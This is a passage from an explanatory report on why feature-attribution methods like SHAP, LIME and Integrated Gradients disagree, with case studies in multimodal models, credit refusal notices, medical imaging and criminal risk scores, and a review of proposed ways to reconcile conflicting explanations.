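To compute the scores faster, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a second network, Seq2SHAP, to predict them from the first model's internal activity. Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 masks, and the two methods' LPB scores had a correlation of 0.99. Kernel SHAP with 200 masks took 3.3 seconds and was slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP, so Seq2SHAP is mainly useful for large numbers of predictions.

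### Video, and the choice between sums and averages

A video can have hundreds of frames, so the choice between sums and averages matters even more. Pollard and Wray calculated both for six models that answer multiple-choice questions. They divided the credit between the video, the question and the answer options, so an equal share would be 33 percent. These are the results for five of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view:

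| Model | Frames | Video share, by sums | Video share, by averages | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on video the most when attributions are summed, but it ranks fourth when they are averaged, with InternVideo first. The averages mostly fall as the number of frames rises, so they are a poor way to compare how much different models use video. They do measure how much a typical frame matters compared with a typical word.

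Pollard and Wray conclude that these models underuse video, but attribution shares alone are weak evidence for this. Video's share for LLaVA-Video was only about 15 percent by either measure, yet removing video lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points. Guessing would score 20 percent, so video accounted for half of the model's advantage over guessing.

The question mattered surprisingly little. Removing it slightly raised the accuracy of four of the six models on EgoSchema and lowered that of the other two by 6 points, which is only three of the 50 answers. Despite the small sample, the models could apparently often choose the right option by matching the options to the video. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong options, the typical answer word became less important while frames and question words became more important, so the shares depend on the test as well as the model.

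Treating each modality as one feature avoids the choice between sums and averages, but the grouping changes how credit is divided, as it did for the loan applicant's documents. If an output requires two image patches and one word, the image gets two thirds of the credit when the patches count separately and half when they count as one feature.

### Do the methods agree?

Hasić and colleagues compared several attribution methods on classifiers for which they knew the relevant modality. Each input paired a picture of a digit with a text containing an unrelated number. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture, and the other the number in the text. The table gives the share of attribution that went to the relevant modality and the number of inputs, out of 100, for which that modality ranked first.

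| Method | Image share, image classifier | Image ranked first | Text share, text classifier | Text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Kernel SHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
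| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

EAGLE searches for the parts of an image that are sufficient and necessary for the output, and MultiViz analyzes how important each modality is and how the modalities interact.

Gradient times input usually ranked the image first for both classifiers, while MM-SHAP usually ranked the text first. MM-SHAP and Kernel SHAP disagreed about the image classifier even though both estimate Shapley values. Exact Shapley values would be zero for a modality the classifier ignores, but Kernel SHAP gave the text 37 percent. This could be sampling error, or the classifier could be reacting to masked text, which it never saw in training. InterSHAP and CMA agreed closely, as expected, because they split the output in the same way. For the image classifier, both gave about 7 percent to interactions, while SHAPE, an older measure based on accuracy, gave them 88 percent.

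Measures of interaction between modalities also disagree when there is nothing to learn. Wenderoth and colleagues compared a network trained on random labels with the network that needed both modalities.

| Measure | Network that needs both modalities | Network trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP (percent) | 98.0 | 57.8 |
| EMAP (gain in F1 score, points) | 43.5 | 0.6 |
| PID (no standard unit) | 0.39 | 0.48 |

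EMAP measures how much interactions improve a model's predictions, and nothing can improve predictions of random labels. InterSHAP measures how much interactions affect the outputs, whether or not the outputs are right. PID, which measures the information available only from two modalities together, scored the random data higher than the data designed to require both modalities.

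## What is at stake in credit, medicine and criminal justice?

Conflicting attributions do harm only if someone acts on one of them. A refused borrower may pay down the wrong debt, a doctor may trust a diagnosis based on a mark on the scan, and a judge may believe that a risk score does not depend on race. In documented cases, people have lost a phone contract, extra medical care or parole over scores that were faulty or unexplained. But the evidence that attribution methods themselves mislead people comes almost entirely from experiments.

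### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues, require US lenders to explain refusals. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with either specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

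Applicants can use the reasons in an adverse action notice to find errors in their records, decide what to improve, or look for signs of discrimination. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes protection against discrimination as one purpose of the notices. A wrong reason can defeat any of these uses. For example, an applicant might dispute a late payment that had little effect on the decision and never check the balance that mattered.

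The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason. The two are hard to reconcile when a model has hundreds of features. If ten features contribute about equally to a refusal, a list of four omits six that could equally count as principal reasons.

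A lender that used a credit score must also give the applicant a second list, which discloses up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The two lists can differ and both be correct, because the score and the lender's decision may come from different models.

Lenders now have less official guidance on complex models than they did in 2024. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered lenders that use AI and take their reasons for refusal from the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the withdrawal did not change the regulation.

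The CFPB has since amended the regulation itself. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, effective July 21, 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. One change removes the provisions that supported liability for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. Lenders may therefore have less legal reason to search their models for proxies for race, but they must still give reasons for refusals.

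### One refused applicant, three answers

The CFPB names two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose that an invented scorecard has a pass mark of 200 and that an applicant scores 182:

| Factor | Applicant | Narrow passes | Gap | All applicants | Gap |
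|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 60 | −15 | 66 | −21 |
| Use of credit limits | 30 | 42 | −12 | 56 | −26 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 31 | −6 | 28 | −3 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 44 | −4 | 45 | −5 |
| Income | 42 | 25 | +17 | 30 | +12 |
| Total | 182 | 202 | −20 | 225 | −43 |

The main reason is late payments under the first method and use of credit limits under the second. The scorecard only adds up points, so each gap is also the factor's marginal SHAP value, with the comparison group as the baseline. The conflict would remain even if the lender replaced the official procedure with SHAP.

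A lender that names four reasons would list the same four factors whichever method it used, only in a different order. If it names just one, the choice of method will determine whether the applicant looks for errors in the payment record or starts paying down credit cards.

A third method ranks the factors by the size of the gap, regardless of direction. In a comparison with applicants who narrowly passed, income would come first, even though it is the applicant's strongest point, and length of credit history would drop out of the top four. The applicant might not notice the mistake, because the CFPB does not require a notice to explain how a factor counted against someone. An applicant who saw "income" listed in the letter would probably conclude that their income was too low.

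In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points to compare with an average. A lender can use SHAP or a similar method to assign each factor a share of the score, but the CFPB accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of either of the two methods it describes. It is unclear how a lender would show this for a model that neither method directly fits.

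### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

The most detailed public test of these tools for refusal notices is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). The two Stanford researchers, working with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research center, used credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train a logistic regression, a small neural network, and two complex models with hundreds of features (an XGBoost model and a larger neural network). They selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10 percent and treated them as refused.

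Each tool had to name the four features that drove each refusal. Five companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. Since nobody knew the correct answers, Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests:

- **Similar applicants.** They looked for other people with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse these people too.
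- **Changed features.** They changed the four features, mostly in the applicant's favor, and checked whether the predicted risk fell below 10 percent.

They also counted how many of the four features each pair of tools had in common.

| Model and tools | Similar applicants approved | Approved after the change | Shared features, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, SHAP (largest positive scores) | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
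| Complex, LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Complex, random features | 33% | 2% | – |
| Logistic regression, SHAP (largest positive scores) | 9% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% | 1.1 |
| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | 2% | – |

SHAP did much better than LIME on the complex models, where LIME was barely better than random features. On the logistic regression, LIME did better in the second test.

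Part of SHAP's advantage comes from how the tools ranked features. The SHAP rows include only tools that picked the features with the largest positive scores, which raised the predicted risk most. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by absolute size, so they could name features that counted in the applicant's favor. Two other SHAP tools used absolute size, and the published averages imply that about 19 percent of their similar applicants were approved, compared with 20 percent for the best LIME tool. A lender choosing between tools should therefore check the ranking rule as well as the method's name.

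Like the AXE measure, the first test can reward a feature the model never uses if it is closely correlated with one the model does use. A lender cannot legally give such a feature as a reason.

Even the better SHAP tools had fewer than two of four features in common on the complex models. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of this disagreement to near-duplicate features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Lenders usually translate features into broader "reason codes" before writing to an applicant, so one tool's 30-day feature and another's 60-day feature could become the same code.

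Grouping features helped less than the study's summary suggests. With 14 categories based on the kind of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 with four categories based only on the type of loan product, but with so few categories, unrelated features often matched. A letter that gave "credit card" as a reason would also tell an applicant very little. The researchers could not test real reason codes because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies.

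In a separate task, the companies had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80 percent of applicants on average, with about eight changes each. For XGBoost, they worked for 36 percent, with an average of 62 changes. One tool reached 98 percent on XGBoost, but no applicant could follow its advice, because it suggested 235 changes per applicant and 28 percent of them were larger than any one-year change in the data. A letter with four accurate reasons can therefore mislead an applicant who reads it as a plan for getting approved.

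Retraining a credit model with a different random seed could change the first reason listed in a refusal notice, which Caraker and colleagues identify as a further legal problem.

All these results come from research models. They show that a lender could easily send a misleading letter, but not how many lenders have done so.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, summarized in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit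 score from an outside company can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that later heard the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. Another court had ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment adequately, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to do so.

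The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice, which in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data the company used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

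The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. For the invented scorecard, the lender could say that 18 more points for use of credit limits would have meant approval. A list of SHAP values for a complex model does not show this, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such values do not in general show how the output responds to a change. The lender would have to query the model directly. The ruling does not forbid attributions, but a company that sent only a list of SHAP values would be taking a legal risk.

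A company cannot avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the information it claims is protected to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit assessment and tools that predict reoffending. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk under separate rules for regulated products, so Article 86 generally does not cover it.

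The GDPR right applies now, but not all of these rights are in force. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone Annex III systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those duties, including Article 13, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is less clear whether a refused applicant can already rely on it.

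Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are a known risk that providers must disclose under Article 13. Their argument is plausible if a provider supplies the rankings as part of its product, but no court has yet decided the question.

### Medicine

In hospitals, a doctor usually reads the explanation, which may be a heatmap that colors the parts of a scan with the highest attributions. A misleading heatmap could lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one.

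Researchers often test heatmaps by comparing them with the areas that radiologists mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate, but all seven located disease significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas of disease and for those with complex shapes.

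Arun, Gaw and colleagues added tests of consistency in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They checked whether maps from eight methods matched the marked areas, depended on what the network had learned, and stayed similar when the network was retrained or replaced with one of a different design. Every method failed at least one test.

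A heatmap can be faithful to a model without matching a radiologist's markings. If the model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap should highlight the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also from 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used attributions to find that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on features such as text markers on the X-rays. The models became much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Choosing the attribution method that best matches expert markings could therefore hide such faults from developers.

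Doctors may also fail to act on a heatmap that reveals a fault in the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomized experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw heatmaps.

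| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 percent without AI. Heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased model by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit. The experiment used written cases, which put no patients at risk, and a single set of heatmaps. Doctors who saw two conflicting maps might become more cautious, or might trust the one that supported their first impression.

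Feature attributions could easily have missed the cause of a well-documented harm from a medical algorithm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An attribution that credited past costs would have been accurate and would probably have looked sensible, because the fault was in the developers' choice of what to predict.

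### Criminal justice

A judge may use a risk score when deciding on bail, a sentence or parole. The defendant needs an explanation to contest the score, but may not be able to get one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the developer of COMPAS kept its weighting of the factors secret. The court required a written warning about this and other limitations, and it did not allow the score to determine the sentence.

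Secrecy can make an ordinary error hard to correct. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) describes Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was denied parole after an incorrect COMPAS score. He had little way to find out how the score had been calculated. An attribution might have helped him, but a better and more direct test would have been for the company to correct the wrong entry and recalculate the score.

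Attributions are much less useful for determining whether COMPAS relies on race. Its questionnaire does not ask about race, and outside researchers cannot run the real formula, so they usually train a substitute model. Krishna and colleagues did this and included race as a feature. A large attribution to race in such a model shows that the substitute used race, but the real tool may have used something correlated with race that the substitute lacked.

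Knowing the formula would not settle the question either. Suppose a risk score is the number of prior arrests, which averages 3 in one racial group and 1 in another of equal size. A defendant from the first group with 3 arrests scores 1 above the overall average of 2.

| Method | Prior arrests | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +1.0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the formula does not contain race, and conditional SHAP correctly shows that race carries information about the score. Neither method can show whether the first group has more arrests because its members commit more crimes or because the police watch them more closely, so they cannot settle whether the score is fair.

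The strongest public evidence about COMPAS and race came from comparing its ratings with whether defendants later reoffended, which revealed error rates that feature attributions do not show. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be correct. Popoola and Sheppard review the result that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot have equal error rates and also indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

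Caraker and colleagues go further and conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxies are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, because training the model with a different random seed can change the result. This objection is serious for an audit presented as covering every future version of a model, but weaker for an audit of one fixed model, because its exact attributions do not change until someone retrains it.

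Attributions can still reveal differences in treatment that outcomes don't show. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute and are both approved. The model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. A count of approvals would show no difference, but attributions with a common baseline could reveal one. The same approach would work for risk scores if auditors could query the real model.

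### Should high-stakes models be directly readable?

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop explaining opaque models and use models that people can read. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and criminal record. The paper's main example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest within two years for three groups:

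- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

The list predicts that nobody else will be rearrested. On the Broward County data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it in seconds and easily find a wrong entry for age or prior offenses. The rules also plainly treat young men more harshly, which a court can then accept or reject.

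The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one. It is less convincing against exact Shapley values, which are not meant to reproduce the model. They have the narrower purpose of dividing a difference in output among the features, and they can do this correctly. Their main problem is that readers often want to know something other than how that difference is divided.

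Readable models are also easier to correct. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied predictions of death from pneumonia. The data suggested that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Their model displays each feature's effect as a separate graph, so doctors could see the problem and remove or redraw the graph for asthma. SHAP might also have revealed the problem in an opaque model, but fixing it would have been harder.

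However, a readable model does not settle which reason to give a refused applicant. The invented scorecard is completely readable, but the main reason for a refusal still changes with the comparison group. In the tests by Blattner and Spiess, the better SHAP tools shared only 2.4 of four features on the logistic regression, which is more than on the complex models but far from agreement. Retraining can also produce equally accurate readable models with different reasons.

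People can also miss the mistakes of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked about 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Judges and doctors might behave differently, since estimating apartment prices is a low-stakes task for online volunteers, but we can't assume that they would.

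Blattner and Spiess do not treat their results as an argument against complex models. They found that some tools identify relevant features far better than chance, and they attribute the difficulty of giving useful advice to the connections between financial behaviors. A model with few features may produce a simpler letter only because it leaves out some of the ways an applicant could become a better risk. More accurate models could also approve people whom a simple scorecard would wrongly refuse, and those people would probably rather have the loan than a clear explanation of why they were refused.

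The case for readable models is strongest in criminal justice, where the data are usually short tables, a readable model can be almost as accurate as a complex one, and defendants need to be able to contest the result. The case is weaker for medical scans, because no short list of rules can classify X-rays as well as a neural network. Credit is in between. A lender that wants to use a complex model could reasonably be required to show that it is more accurate than the best readable one, since the applicant bears most of the harm when a reason is hard to verify.

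## What should be done when explanations disagree?

A lender, hospital or court that keeps a complex model needs a way to handle conflicting explanations of the same decision. Few of the people Krishna and colleagues surveyed had a principled way to do this. Many conflicts disappear once both explanations use the same settings. For the rest, researchers have proposed averaging the explanations, looking for groups of records on which the methods agree, retraining the model, and showing people the conflict.

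### A procedure for investigating a conflict

1. State the question. "Why did this applicant score lower than people who narrowly passed?" and "What would raise the score?" need different calculations. If the question is about the effect of a change, query the model directly.
2. Match the settings. Both explanations should cover the same output on the same scale, divide the input into the same features, and use the same baseline and value function.
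3. Rule out sampling noise. Run each method with several random seeds, then again with many more samples.
4. Look for correlated features and interactions. To find an interaction, change two features separately and then together. If the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, the features interact.
5. Decide. Use the explanation whose definition fits the question, or report both if neither fits better.

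Sarpong and Commey propose a similar protocol, in which a disagreement counts as substantive only after an analyst has matched the settings and measured each method's approximation error against a larger run. For tabular data, they recommend using marginal Tree SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when one column is partly calculated from another.

LIME users can check for sampling noise in a single run with BayesLIME, introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). It gives an uncertainty interval for each score and estimates how many altered copies of the input are needed to narrow that interval.

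Suppose a lender has these four explanations of the toy credit score *a*·*b*² + 0.1*a*, for the applicant with an income and a repayment record of 1:

| Explanation | Income | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, baseline (2, 0) | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| Kernel SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradient | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The two Kernel SHAP results agree when they use the same baseline. The plain gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it isn't relevant if the question is how the applicant came to score 1.1. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients still rank the features in opposite orders when both use a baseline of (0, 0). Sampling noise can't be the cause, since both results are exact.

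The fourth step finds the cause. Income alone raises the score by 0.1, the repayment record alone adds nothing, and the two together add 1.1, so the interaction is worth 1.0. Every method below gives income the same 0.1 for its own effect. They differ only in how they credit the interaction:

| Method | Interaction credited to income | Interaction credited to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
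| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LIME (weight halved per removal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No further test of the model could show which split is right. The lender can still report that 0.1 of the score came from income alone and 1.0 came from having both an income and a good repayment record, a statement consistent with all four methods.

### Averaging and voting

The result of a vote among methods depends on which ones are included. On the toy score, the four gradient methods put the repayment record first and the other three put income first, so the repayment record wins. If an analyst leaves out SmoothGrad and gradient times input, which almost duplicate the plain gradient here, income wins by three to two.

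In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) convert each method's scores to ranks and average the ranks, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. One of their measures of agreement is whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another. To test a combined ranking, they used it to weight the features in a program that predicts each case from its five most similar cases. AGREE did at least as well as a plain average of ranks on seven of eight data sets for single predictions, but it did not significantly improve results for global rankings.

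This test rewards features that help predict the true outcome, whether or not the original model used them. The weighting is also risky because, if one method is faithful and the others share a fault, the faithful one gets the least weight. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie later weights explanations by their robustness instead, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

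Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose new weights for every prediction, so that the combined explanation does as well as possible on a chosen measure of quality. For measures based on squared error, they prove that

error of the average = average of the errors − spread of the explanations around their average.

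Averaging explanations that disagree is more accurate than relying on a typical one, but not necessarily more accurate than relying on the best one. Suppose that removing a feature lowers a model's output by 1.0, and two explanations predict drops of 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, but their average, 0.9, has a squared error of only 0.01. If the explanations instead predict 1.2 and 1.6, their average, 1.4, has a squared error of 0.16, four times that of the better explanation.

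Decker and colleagues found the same when they combined seven methods for each of five networks in tests on photographs. The table shows infidelity scores, where lower is better.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
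| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Combining the methods with optimized weights always beat the best single method, while the plain average never did. The optimized weights also worked on changes to the images that were not used to choose them. Combining methods takes more computing time, because every method has to run on every prediction.

However, the user still has to choose the measure. Someone who knows that infidelity is the right one may not need to combine methods, because a formula gives the scores that minimize it. Estimating those scores for an image with thousands of pixels could take many queries, though. Decker and colleagues also rescale every score to between 0 and 1, so an applicant couldn't tell from their combined explanation whether income helped or hurt.

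Some proposals combine explanations of several models. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) gives more weight to explanations of more accurate models. Like averaging over retrained models, this may help a researcher learn about the data, but it doesn't explain the particular model used to refuse a loan.

### Does consensus mean truth?

Agreement between methods does not by itself validate their explanations. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 91.4 percent of 500 high-risk security decisions, and treats this as strong evidence that its explanations are consistent. According to the paper, its SHAP tool could not handle the type of model that LIME explained, so the two sets of scores apparently came from different models. If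 so, the agreement suggests that those features stand out in the data, but not that either explanation is faithful to its model.

Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, so both gave credit use an attribution of zero in models A and B, even though the two models respond to it in opposite ways.

Agreement between methods is better evidence of faithfulness when the methods work differently. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) cautiously accepts agreement as a proxy for faithfulness in that case, but warns that some methods correlate by design. Even when two dissimilar methods agree, the paper concludes only that they are probably about equally faithful or equally unfaithful.

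The strongest evidence for consensus concerns agreement between models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations of equally accurate models with the true effects in the data. The more the models' explanations agreed, the better they recovered those effects. On the study's two measures, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.79 for SHAP, and 0.22 and 0.70 for LIME. Such agreement can therefore help a business researcher learn what drives sales, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know about one model.

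### Dividing the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues look for groups of records in which methods agree. Their algorithm, GRANITE, works like a decision tree. It tries splitting the records on each feature, measures how far two explanations differ on each side, keeps the split that reduces the difference most, and repeats. In their example model, 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, a split between *X*₂ = +1 and *X*₂ = −1 makes the effect of *X*₁ equal to 3*X*₁ in one region and −3*X*₁ in the other, so no interaction is left to divide.

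GRANITE was tested on three models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so one attribution for "hour" across all days can mislead. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on new data, as a range over the three models.

| Source of disagreement in single predictions | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
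|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all of each interaction or none of it | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Filling in missing features conditionally or marginally | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

These are large reductions for a few simple regions. SHAP counts part of each interaction, so reducing the first kind of disagreement also brings SHAP closer to the other methods.

But GRANITE achieves agreement partly by comparing each record only with others in its region, which changes the question being answered. Suppose the toy applicant's region contains only people with a repayment record of 1. The score there is 1.1*a*, and with a baseline of (0, 1), Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all attribute 1.1 to income and 0 to repayment. These attributions are correct for comparisons among people with equally good records, but they would mislead anyone who did not know about the restriction. Two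 similar applicants on opposite sides of a boundary could also receive different explanations.

GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. The toy score's interaction changes smoothly, so GRANITE could need many regions to remove most of it. The algorithm can also require a lot of computation. With 1,000 records and ten features, it needs about 10 million model outputs, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of records. So far, Herbinger and colleagues have minimized interactions and the effects of correlation separately, and only for tabular data.

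*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* extends this analysis to groups of features, such as patches of pixels. If income and repayment record count as one feature in the toy score, every method in the interaction table gives that feature 1.1. The applicant then no longer learns how much each contributed, but the methods disagreed about that in this case.

### Training models so that their explanations agree

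Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to have similar explanations under the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A setting controls how much weight agreement gets. On California housing data, training with equal weights raised the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order from 87 to 96 percent. The share for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 to 79 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

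Accuracy fell modestly, by less than two percentage points on the electricity data, and the networks still outperformed a linear model on all three data sets. However, each data set had only six or seven features.

Agreement would be worthless if the explanations had become uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. LIME ranked at least one of them in the top five in 11.8 percent of its explanations of ordinary networks and 9.1 percent of its explanations of networks trained to make explanations agree. Random rankings would do so more than 98 percent of the time. The explanations had therefore not become random, but this test doesn't show whether they correctly rank the features that matter.

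The training also made the models closer to linear. On the toy score, an extreme version of this would replace the model with 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*. The applicant would still score 1.1, and Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the plain gradient would all give 0.6 and 0.5. But someone with no income and a perfect repayment record would score 0.5 instead of 0. The methods would agree because the lender had a different model, which may or may not be a better one.

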